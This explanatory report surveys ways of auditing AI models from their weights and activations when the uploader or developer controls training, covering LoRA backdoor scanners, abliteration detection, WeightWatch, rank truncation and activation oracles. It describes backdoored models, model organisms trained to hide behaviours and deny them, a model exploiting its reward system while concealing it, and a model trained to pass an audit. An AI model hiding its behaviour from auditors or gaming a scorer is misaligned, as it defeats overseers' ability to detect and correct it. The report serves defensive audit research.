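# How well AI auditing defences withstand adversaries who know the audit and control the weights

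## What is a model audit, and what can an adversary who holds the weights do?

A model audit is an examination of a finished AI model, before or after its release, to find behaviour that its users or overseers would object to. The behaviour might be a readiness to help with crimes, a secret loyalty to some government, or a fault that appears only when someone types a particular phrase. Many auditors question the model and read its answers. Others examine the numbers that make up the model (its weights) or the numbers it computes as it runs, because a model can give harmless answers to every question an auditor thinks of and still carry the behaviour. But whoever produced the model also controlled those numbers, and may have shaped them with the audit in mind.

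The word "audit" often covers more than a single model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for third-party checks on a whole company, including its staff, computing records and decision-making. Methods that read weights and activations have a narrower purpose, which is to reach a verdict on one model.

### A platform and an upload

Suppose a website hosts AI models for anyone to download, as Hugging Face and CivitAI do. A user uploads a modified version of a well-known language model and describes it as better at tax questions. The website must decide whether to host it.

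The platform receives a file of weights. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, and its weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, mostly arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes when it processes an input, so they change with each input while the weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, which changes its weights. If the platform has a trusted copy of the original model, called the reference model, it can compute the weight difference ΔW for each matrix by subtracting the reference matrix from the matching uploaded one.

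Many uploads are smaller than a full model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a compact correction to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA writes the change as ΔW = BA, where B is 4,096 × r, A is r × 4,096, and r is the rank. With r = 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the matrix they modify. A LoRA adapter is a set of such pairs, so anyone who uploads one gives the platform ΔW directly. If someone uploads a complete fine-tuned model instead, the platform has to identify the original model and subtract its weights to get ΔW.

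Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) study this decision for image models in *Evaluation without Generation*. CivitAI alone reported that hundreds of thousands of new LoRA adapters were trained in a single month, far too many for people to test by hand. Testing whether an adapter can produce child sexual abuse material by trying to generate it is also unlawful in the United States and elsewhere. The auditor can therefore examine only the base weights and the adapter's changes to them. What counts as harmful also depends partly on policy, since one platform might allow some adult content but nothing involving minors. For these reasons, the researchers test only whether someone fine-tuned the adapter directly on data from a forbidden category. They acknowledge that this misses harm that arises when users combine several adapters.

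On language-model platforms too, knowing a fact about a model does not settle what to do about it. Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and people who use it rarely hide it. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The company's policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals need not have that purpose, so even a perfect detector of missing refusals would not show which models to remove. In October Hugging Face removed one model marketed for offensive hacking and left up others from the same uploader.

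Platforms already scan uploads for malware. Hugging Face runs every file through a malware scanner each time a user commits a change, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, checked all 3,273,389 public model repositories there and found five malicious ones. The main campaign attached a Windows trojan to the end of model files. A learned behaviour adds no foreign code to the file. It consists of weights that look like any other weights, so a malware scanner has nothing to match.

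The hardest learned behaviour to find by testing is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The tax model might answer correctly until a question includes a certain odd phrase, and then recommend a fraudulent scheme. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* that running test inputs is impractical when a platform has thousands of adapters to screen and does not know the trigger. Language models read text in fragments called tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers. Trying them all at a million a second would take about ten billion years. A search guided by the model's internals can do much better than blind trial, which is one reason to want access to them.

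### Auditing a model and monitoring it

The alternative to judging a model in advance is to monitor its inputs and outputs while people use it, and step in when something goes wrong. This suits a company that runs the model on its own servers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that proved excessively flattering, then went back to the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this case with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Nobody can recall those copies or monitor them centrally, and users can switch off any filter that comes with them. Upload is therefore close to the last point at which a platform's decision can affect every copy.

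Audit findings can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about a company's AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the company keeps changing the system. A downloadable model file, by contrast, stays as it was on the day of the audit, and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, shows whether a given copy is the audited one. But anyone who downloads the file can modify it and upload the result, which then needs its own audit.

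### What the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor is allowed to look at. It calls access to the training process "outside-the-box" access.

| Access | What the auditor has | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions, hand-written attacks, search by trial |
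| Grey-box | Some internals, such as output probabilities or certain activations | Searches guided by those numbers |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients (how outputs respond to small changes) and the ability to fine-tune | Guided search for bad inputs, study of internal mechanisms, training that brings out dormant abilities |
| Training-process | Data, code, documentation, internal test results | Tracing a fault to a dataset or a decision |

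An intermediate arrangement lets auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's machines without copying the weights.

Relying on black-box access has two problems. A finite number of questions can reveal a failure but cannot establish that none exists, unless the auditor adds assumptions about the questions nobody asked. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Yet when Tlaie and Farrell surveyed outside assessments in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025), most were black-box.

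White-box access does not guarantee a better audit. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent searching for hidden behaviours did best with black-box tools, even though the researchers had also offered it tools that read activations. Within the limits set by access, how much an auditor finds depends on its tools.

The hosting platform holds every weight of the uploaded model but usually knows nothing about its training beyond what the uploader chose to write. An outside auditor of a large AI company may have documents and staff interviews but no access to the weights.

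### Who is trying to pass the audit

A claim that an audit is "robust" means little without a threat model, which describes the adversary's goal, knowledge, powers and constraints. The goal might be a working backdoor or a model that never refuses requests. The adversary's knowledge of the audit can range from none to a full copy of its code. They may control the training data, some of the weights or all of them. Their main constraint is that the model must stay useful, because a model ruined by the changes made to pass the audit poses no threat. They also have limited time and computing budget. An adaptive adversary knows how the audit works and shapes the model to pass it.

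*LoRAScan* (2026), which proposes a screening method, gives a typical threat model for an adversary who uploads an adapter. The attacker controls the adapter's training completely but cannot alter the base model, and the adapter must behave normally whenever the trigger is absent. The defender can read the adapter's weights but does not know whether there is a backdoor, what would trigger it or what it would do. The uploader may well know the audit too, if the platform took it from a published paper. The adapter must also do its advertised task well, such as answering tax questions, or people won't download it. Someone who uploads a complete model has more freedom, because they can change any weight. They can also tell the platform which base model they started from, and if the auditor trusts that claim, the adversary chooses the reference model for the audit.

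An outside training provider has more power still. For example, a bank might send its data to a contractor and receive a finished credit-scoring model. The contractor chose the starting weights, the training procedure and perhaps extra data, and the bank may have no trusted earlier model to compare the result with. The contractor might want a secret way to turn a refusal into an approval. Its model must pass the bank's acceptance test, which it has probably read because the test is in the contract. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many such parties, which makes it easier for one of them to add a backdoor and harder to determine afterwards who did it.

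A developer under external audit controls the evidence as well as the weights, so it could show the auditor one model and deploy another. Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four assurance levels by how much trust in the company each requires. At the lowest level, auditors work for some weeks through a black-box interface, largely trust the company's statements and cannot detect intentional concealment. At the second, they check that the audited model is the deployed one, but still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. Auditors first get full white-box access at the third level, but a company that had compromised the monitoring equipment could still avoid detection. Only the highest level aims to catch determined deception, and the researchers judged it infeasible in January 2026. Unlike an anonymous uploader, a developer is constrained by employees who may disclose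 wrongdoing, records of computing use and a reputation to lose.

These situations also differ in cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the lowest level of company audit costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. A platform that receives thousands of adapters needs an automatic check that costs almost nothing per file, and an uploader may be able to run the same check on their own hardware.

### Three levels of concealment

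Auditing experiments use models with a known hidden behaviour, called model organisms, so that researchers can tell whether the audit found the behaviour. How hard anyone tried to hide the behaviour matters as much as the behaviour itself.

With no concealment, the behaviour is present but nobody has trained the model to hide it. This category includes public abliterated models, whose uploaders advertise the change, and many model organisms when they first come out of training. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA adapters to implant 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties. They found that the resulting models often stated the behaviour when asked about it.

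Sheshadri and colleagues used a further stage of training to teach models not to confess. They used an automated system to extract confessions, had another model rewrite the answers so that they gave nothing away, and trained on the rewritten versions. Confessions became much rarer. The researchers wanted to imitate a secretive model, since more capable systems might hide their aims competently without anyone's help, and the result is a fair imitation. But the training targeted only what the model said and didn't reward it for looking normal to a tool that reads weights or activations. If such a tool succeeds on these models, that is no evidence of how it would perform against an adversary who trained the model with the tool in mind.

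A model optimised against the audit is trained to pass it while keeping the behaviour and staying useful. This can completely change the audit's results. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) built an audit that separated public abliterations from harmless edits well. Hurtado then trained a model that passed the audit and still answered harmful requests, but showed this for only one model family at one size.

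### Reading a detector's score

Most of these audits give each model a suspicion score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold, which someone has to choose. Suppose four bad models score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five harmless ones score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. With the threshold at 5, the audit flags three of the four bad models, a true positive rate of 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless models, a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches every bad model but raises the false positive rate to 40%.

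AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad model scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The four bad and five harmless models here form 20 pairs. The bad models scoring 9 and 8 are each above all five harmless ones, the one scoring 6 is above four, and the one scoring 3 is above three. The bad model scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

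An audit with a high AUROC can still be unworkable for a platform when bad models are rare. Hurtado reports an AUROC of 0.95, with a true positive rate of 93% and a false positive rate of 14% at his chosen threshold. If 100 of 10,000 uploads were bad, an audit with those rates would catch 93 of them but also flag 1,386 harmless ones, so about one flag in sixteen would be correct. Hurtado therefore recommends that a flag lead to a review rather than automatic rejection. The rates are rough because they come from 57 abliterated models and 37 harmless ones.

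All these figures also assume that the bad models resemble those in the test set and that each gets one attempt. An uploader with a copy of the audit can keep trying. If each new version of a bad model had an independent 7% chance of passing, the uploader would need about fourteen versions, on average, to get one through, even without training any of them against the audit.

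## What can an auditor learn from the weights alone?

An auditor who has ΔW can analyse it without running the model or knowing any trigger. The analysis also takes little compute. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) proposes a scanner that takes under a second per adapter on an ordinary processor. The results describe the size and shape of the change that training made to the weights. The auditor still has to infer what the model learned, and the evidence for that inference is uneven.

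### Splitting a weight change into pieces

A matrix turns one list of numbers into another. The simplest kind, called a rank-one matrix, measures how strongly its input resembles one pattern and outputs a proportional amount of a second pattern. It is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 4) gives a table with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), each a multiple of the other.

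Every matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, and a standard procedure called singular value decomposition finds a convenient set of them:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

In each piece, v is the input pattern, u is the output pattern, and the singular value σ is the strength. All the patterns have length one, the v's are at right angles to each other, and so are the u's. The procedure lists the pieces from strongest to weakest. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 pieces per matrix by construction, so the auditor looks at how unevenly the strength is spread among them.

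Training on a narrow task tends to make the list uneven. For each input a matrix receives, training nudges the matrix by a rank-one amount, which pairs that input with a change to the output. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, work through the extreme case, where training keeps repeating a single input v. Let gₜ be the gradient at step t, meaning how the error grows as the matrix's output changes, and let η be the step size. After T steps the total change is

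ΔW = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T)vᵀ.

Every nudge contains the same v, so the total is still one piece however long training lasts. Real fine-tuning spreads the change over more pieces, because it uses many inputs and because the inputs to a given matrix shift as earlier layers change. A backdoor should be closer to the one-piece case, because its training examples share a trigger and often a response.

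Abliteration produces an uneven list for a different reason. In basic abliteration, the editor removes the part of a matrix's output that lies along one direction associated with refusing, so the difference between the old and new matrices has rank one.

### Rank-one energy

A simple measure of unevenness is the rank-one energy, the strongest piece's share of the total when each singular value is squared:

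E₁ = σ₁² / Σσᵢ²

If the singular values are (10, 1, 1, 1), E₁ is 100/103, or 0.97, and one piece accounts for almost the whole change. If they are (3, 3, 3, 3), E₁ is 9/36, or 0.25, the lowest value possible with four pieces. The score does not depend on the size of the change, so (100, 10, 10, 10) also gives 0.97.

Hurtado averages E₁ over the matrices through which the attention and feed-forward blocks in the model's middle layers write their results. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Used alone, E₁ separated his abliterated models from the harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.90. On model families not used to set the threshold, it flagged 72% of abliterated models and 11% of harmless ones.

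A high E₁ shows that someone made a concentrated edit, but not what the edit was for. Swapping the audited model and the reference turns ΔW into −ΔW, which has the same singular values, so an edit that removes refusals gets the same score as the edit that would restore them. A rank-one LoRA adapter scores exactly 1 whatever it has learned. Hurtado acknowledges that E₁ responds to aggressive harmless edits and to safety hardening, and he pairs it with a signal from the activations for that reason. His harmless models included no safety-hardened ones, so the false positive rate could be higher on a platform that hosts them.

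The score also depends on which model the auditor uses as the reference. Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the original chat model and got an E₁ of 1.0. E₁ fell to 0.77, still high enough for detection, when the reference was the earlier model that the developer had turned into the chat model, because ΔW then also contained all the ordinary chat training.

### Scanners for backdoored adapters

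Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues ask for more than one number. Their scanner reads a single layer, the twenty-first, and takes the change to each of the four matrices in its attention block, known as the query, key, value and output projections. For each projection it computes five statistics:

- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the Frobenius norm, √Σσᵢ², which measures the overall size of the change;
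- the concentration σ₁/Σσᵢ, a relative of E₁ without the squares, which gives 0.77 for (10, 1, 1, 1);
- the spectral entropy, which is high when the strength is evenly spread (1.39 for four equal values, 0.79 for (10, 1, 1, 1));
- the kurtosis of the entries of ΔW, which is high when a few entries are extreme.

That makes 20 numbers per adapter. A logistic regression trained on labelled examples combines them into a suspicion score by converting their weighted sum into a probability.

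The researchers made all the adapters themselves. For each of three base models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), they trained 400 harmless adapters on eight public datasets, covering tasks such as coding and question answering. They also trained 100 backdoored adapters, poisoning between 1% and 5% of the training examples. Half of these had a meaningless rare token as the trigger and half had an ordinary-looking phrase. After training on these 500 adapters, the scanner correctly classified all 50 new harmless and 50 new backdoored adapters it was tested on for each base model.

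The perfect score applies to a narrow set of conditions. The test backdoors used the same two kinds of trigger as the training backdoors, and the harmless test adapters came from four of the eight datasets used for the harmless training adapters. None of the fifty harmless adapters caused a false alarm, but a sample that small is also compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 6%. Each model family also needed its own trained detector. The most informative single statistic was concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma, and the researchers found no common backdoor pattern across the three.

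Some evidence suggests that the scanner detects the backdoor itself. In the Llama adapters, the researchers translated the strongest output pattern of one projection into vocabulary words. With 5% poisoning, the word the backdoor was meant to produce ranked around fifth on average. With 1% poisoning, it was usually missing from the top twenty, although the scanner still caught those adapters. An auditor can therefore read the hidden response directly from ΔW only when the poisoning is heavy.

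An outside test of an earlier version of the scanner gave a much worse result. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) tested the version described in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), which condenses one layer into five numbers instead of 20. They used PADBench, a library of 13,300 adapters built by a different group. When the detector was trained on one type of backdoor and tested on another, its average AUROC was 0.48. Training on three types and testing on a fourth gave 0.47. Neither result is better than guessing. Unfamiliar attacks can't be the whole explanation, because even with the same attack in training and testing, the scanner scored only 0.41 to 0.64 on three of the four types. The 20-number version might do better, but PADBench supplies only the query and value projections, so nobody could run it there in full.

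Pitzalis and colleagues built a detector that keeps separate statistics for every layer and every attention head, a subdivision of the attention block. Its AUROC averaged 0.87 when it was trained on one attack and tested on another, and 0.94 when it was trained on three. On adapters like those in its training set, it reached 0.999. When they withheld all adapters made with AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that gives different matrices different ranks, the AUROC on those adapters dropped to 0.26. A score well below 0.5 means the detector mostly ranked harmless adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. A platform can usually see which variant an uploader used, but it would still need labelled backdoored examples of each.

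### A scanner based on size

Lelle's scanner measures the size of the weight change, ΔW, rather than its concentration. It computes the Frobenius norm of ΔW for each of an adapter's 196 matrices, corrects for the matrix's dimensions, and calculates how much the corrected norms vary within the adapter.

Lelle also made the test adapters. Each was trained on 546 public examples to turn a small language model into a filter that labels prompts as attacks or benign. For the backdoored versions, Lelle added 15 to 24 examples in which an attack followed a citation of a technical standard and was labelled "benign". On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the size variation separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones, including adapters whose backdoor worked only about a third of the time. However, the lowest backdoored value was only about 1% above the highest clean one, and the four clean adapters differed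 from each other only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data.

Lelle then repeated the test on two other base models:

| Base model | Clean / backdoored adapters | AUROC, variation in size | AUROC, average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4 / 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 / 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 / 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

On the 7B model, changing the random seed moved the statistic more than adding the backdoor did, and none of the statistics Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. A different statistic worked on the Llama model, but that test used only six adapters, which is very weak evidence. With three backdoored and three clean adapters, a useless statistic would separate the groups perfectly one time in ten, counting both directions, and Lelle tried many statistics. Thresholds also did not carry over between adapter ranks. The threshold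 set at rank 16 caught no backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A platform could set a separate threshold for each rank, since rank is easy to read from the file, but the failure on the 7B model has no similar fix.

The two scanners also differ in which statistics best detect a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found size to be the least informative of their statistics and concentration among the best. In Lelle's adapters, size detected backdoors, while concentration performed close to chance. This may be because Lelle's backdoors changed the feed-forward matrices most, and the other scanner doesn't read those. The tasks may also matter, since an adapter that answers every prompt with one of two words is a narrow change even without a backdoor. Neither statistic looks like a general sign of a backdoor.

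None of these studies tested an adversary who knew which statistics the detector used. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who does not adapt to the detector, and call robustness to adaptive attackers an open problem. Lelle's threat model gives the attacker full control over training, but the experiments only add poisoned examples and train as usual. Pitzalis and colleagues also leave adaptive attackers to future work. All of these scores are therefore for backdoors made without any attempt to hide them in ΔW.

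CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) describes a two-stage approach that the security firm's researchers developed to detect backdoored LoRA models before deployment. Because this is a vendor's account of its own tool, it carries less weight than a test by an outside group, such as the PADBench one.

### Using the weight difference to decide where to look

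The scanners reduce ΔW to a few summary numbers and discard the patterns u and v. Zhong and Raghunathan's method, WeightWatch, keeps the 20 strongest output patterns (u) from each of the two matrices that write a layer's results, which gives 40 directions per layer. It then runs the model and measures how closely the activations for each token line up with each direction. The directions come from the weights, but the method still needs inputs because it measures activations.

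WeightWatch first processes ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest alignment seen for each direction. It then flags any later input that falls outside that range on any direction. Suppose a direction's alignment has stayed between −0.10 and 0.20 over thousands of conversations, and a new prompt produces 0.45. The prompt has activated something that fine-tuning added to the model more strongly than any of those conversations did.

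The false positive rate has a simple bound. Suppose the method has processed n − 1 ordinary inputs. The next input is as likely as any of the others to have the highest value on a given direction, and as likely to have the lowest, so it falls outside the earlier range with probability 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. Zhong and Raghunathan leave out the last three layers, which gives 1,160 directions for a 32-layer model and a bound of about 5% after 45,000 inputs. They measured rates below 1% in the backdoor tests. The bound depends on future traffic resembling past traffic, so a platform would see more alarms if its users suddenly took up a new subject.

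WeightWatch was tested on nine backdoor set-ups in which a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. Other researchers had published the models for six of them, which makes the test more independent than the scanners' own tests. In eight set-ups, WeightWatch flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations. On five models poisoned through human-feedback training, it caught at least 98.7%, while BEAT, a method that uses only inputs and outputs, caught between 0.3% and 32% at a 2% false positive rate.

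The figure for the ninth set-up, a LoRA model with several triggers, was 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to trigger words that also occur in ordinary conversations, such as "2024". When they retrained the model with made-up trigger words, detection from the prompt alone rose from 27% to 53%, but detection over the whole conversation only reached 70%, so common words can't be the full explanation. The quality of the test models also mattered. An earlier batch of fully fine-tuned models, trained on poorer data, gave incoherent answers, and WeightWatch flagged only 56% and 73% of conversations on two of its three trigger types. After the researchers improved the data and retrained the models, those figures rose to 100% and 93%.

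WeightWatch can also help an auditor who has no particular suspicion. Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, collected the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction, and had another language model summarise what those conversations had in common. Qwen had 26 directions that concerned emoji, while the other models had one or two each. In a follow-up test with 50 suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and the researchers found that about one in a thousand examples in OLMo's public training data were of this kind.

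This kind of search can find only behaviour that some conversation in the collection brings out. If none contains the trigger, the backdoor's direction is still in ΔW, but the auditor can't tell what it does. This is a serious gap for a platform that must judge a model before release, since WeightWatch's best results come from catching a trigger when somebody uses it. Zhong and Raghunathan also say the method is not robust against an adversary who knows about it. The method also needs the base model's weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied the same decomposition directly to the fine-tuned weights instead, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

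### Keeping only the strongest piece

Rank truncation uses the decomposition to build a new model for the auditor to question. It adds only the strongest piece of each ΔW to the reference model. The idea is that a model with a hidden behaviour has learned both to perform the behaviour and to deny it. If the behaviour is in the strongest piece and the denial is in the weaker ones, truncation removes the denial and keeps the behaviour.

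AuditBench's 56 model organisms suit this idea because each was trained to have one hidden behaviour and then trained not to confess it. In one trial, truncated versions of these models answered 15 general questions about unusual traits. An AI investigator read the answers, made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if at least one was right. Its success rate was 85–98%, depending on the group of models, for those that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents describing it. For those that had learned it from transcripts of conversations showing the behaviour, the rate was 18–38%, which is about what the investigator achieved without truncation.

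The training method changes the result in two ways. First, documents that describe a behaviour teach the model to talk about it, whereas transcripts only teach the model to act it out. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour 59% of the time and the transcript-trained ones 10.5%. Truncation can at best undo the later training, so it can't recover a confession the model wouldn't have made before that training. Second, the weight changes have different shapes. Stable rank, which is 1/E₁ for a single matrix, estimates how many pieces matter. It was mostly close to 1 in document-trained adapters and more often higher in transcript-trained ones, so the behaviour of transcript-trained models may be spread over several pieces. Nobody has checked directly that the strongest piece holds the behaviour and the weaker ones the denial.

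The method also struggled with a model that had learned to exploit 52 biases in the system that scored its answers. The investigator identified none of the biases with one piece per matrix, and three of the 52 with two or three pieces. An auditor of an unfamiliar upload doesn't know how many hidden behaviours it has or whether the uploader trained it on documents or transcripts, so if the truncated model's answers reveal no hidden behaviours, that is weak evidence that the upload has none.

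## What can an auditor learn from a model's activations?

A model's activations show how it handles a particular input. An auditor can record them at a chosen moment, such as when the model declines to reveal something, and try to work out what information it is using. This takes more compute than analysing ΔW because the auditor has to run the model. The result also depends on which inputs the auditor tries.

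Auditors usually look at the residual stream, a list of several thousand numbers that the model keeps for each token and updates at every layer. Here h stands for this list at one token and one layer. Methods for interpreting h produce anything from a single score to a paragraph of English.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe turns h into a score by multiplying each number in it by a weight and adding up the results:

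s = w·h + b

The auditor collects activations from labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fits w and b so that the two groups get different scores. With w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the activation (3, 1) scores 5 and (1, 4) scores −2. A probe takes very little compute to run, but it needs labelled examples of whatever it should detect, so an auditor can use it to check for a suspected behaviour but not to discover an unsuspected one. Hurtado's second signal, the refusal activation gap, also reduces activations to a single number, using a measure chosen in advance.

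A very accurate probe may not be detecting what the auditor thinks it is. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, a game in which the model hints at a secret word without saying it. Their probes identified which of five words a copy was hiding with near-perfect accuracy, even when the prompt had nothing to do with the game. However, the training and test data included activations from the same copies, so the probes may have learned to recognise each copy rather than its word, in which case they would not help with a newly uploaded model.

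A sparse autoencoder looks for patterns without labels. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a restricted internal code. In the sparse kind, the code can have a great many entries, but only a few may be active at once. It rebuilds each activation as

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a learned direction and each f is its strength, usually zero. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the copy, plus a penalty for using many directions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain the reasoning behind this. A model may represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the concepts overlap, and a sparse code can separate them.

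The directions come without names, so a person or another model looks at the texts on which a direction is most active and writes a label for what they share. The usual test of a label is whether it predicts where else the direction will be active. Šekrst and Geld note that a label can pass this test even if it describes something that tends to occur alongside what the direction represents.

A sparse autoencoder can also lack the direction an auditor needs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the system scoring its answers, and to conceal this. One symptom was that it put chocolate in recipes. Their sparse autoencoder, trained on general text, had a direction for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting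 the scoring system, and it did not reliably help an AI investigator find the common cause of the model's symptoms. An earlier team had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but a platform examining an uploaded model rarely has that data.

### Subtracting one model's activations from another's

An auditor with a reference model can run both models on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other:

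δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(reference)

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how fine-tuning changed middle-layer activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. They then averaged the differences at each token position. Averaging cancels out differences peculiar to individual passages and leaves the changes that fine-tuning made across all of them.

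The Activation Difference Lens is a pair of methods for interpreting the average difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The first finds the vocabulary words that the difference most resembles. The second adds a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the first method produced words including "stocks" and "investments", and the second made the model give investment tips when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

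The study covered 33 model organisms built on seven base models. An AI investigator given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Much of this success may come from how researchers make model organisms. When every training example shares a subject, the model can learn a bias towards that subject that shows up even on unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated text into the training data, the trace mostly disappeared, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. They warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models with broader training, and the same warning applies to most of the verbaliser experiments below.

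### Asking questions about an activation

An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. (An introspection adapter instead trains the fine-tuned model to state what it has learned.) Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built verbalisers that answer whatever question the auditor asks. Each oracle is a copy of the original model with a LoRA adapter. The auditor writes a question preceded by some placeholder tokens. Early in the oracle's computation, the software adds a recorded activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

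h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars mean length. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the formula first shrinks v to length 10, so that activations from different layers have comparable strength.

The oracle learned from about a million examples with known answers, of three kinds:

- questions about a hidden instruction, such as one telling the model to act like a pirate, which the oracle had to answer from the activations alone;
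- yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review was positive;
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the stretch of text that produced the activations.

Any text can supply examples of the last kind, so nobody has to label them. Training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end processor.

None of these activations came from a fine-tuned model, but Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on fine-tuned models that kept secrets. On 20 Taboo models, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that secretly followed a coded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier internals-based method scored 52%. In one of the three secret-keeping tests, the best method that used only the model's text did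 better than the oracle.

Bersia and Gaintseva's standard oracle did far better at the same game, naming the word 93% of the time when the activations came from answers in which the model was giving a hint. The two teams used different base models, prompts and training data. In Karvonen and colleagues' Taboo models, 90% of the fine-tuning data was general chat, included to avoid an artificially obvious trace. An auditor therefore can't expect a success rate from one set-up to hold in another.

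The oracle's wrong answers are hard to spot because Karvonen and colleagues did not train it to express uncertainty, and it often guesses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that leading questions make guessing easier. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible answer without using the activation. In their tests of oracles, rewording a question raised or lowered scores by up to ten percentage points.

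### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

A natural language autoencoder needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the audited one. The describer receives an activation h and writes a short text z. The reconstructor receives only the text and produces an activation ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to minimise the average of

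‖h − ĥ‖²

so a description is good if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it writes several descriptions of each activation and training favours those that lead to smaller errors.

The study measures reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If those errors are 3 and 10, the score is 0.7. The study's autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

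This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the describer for drifting far from that style.

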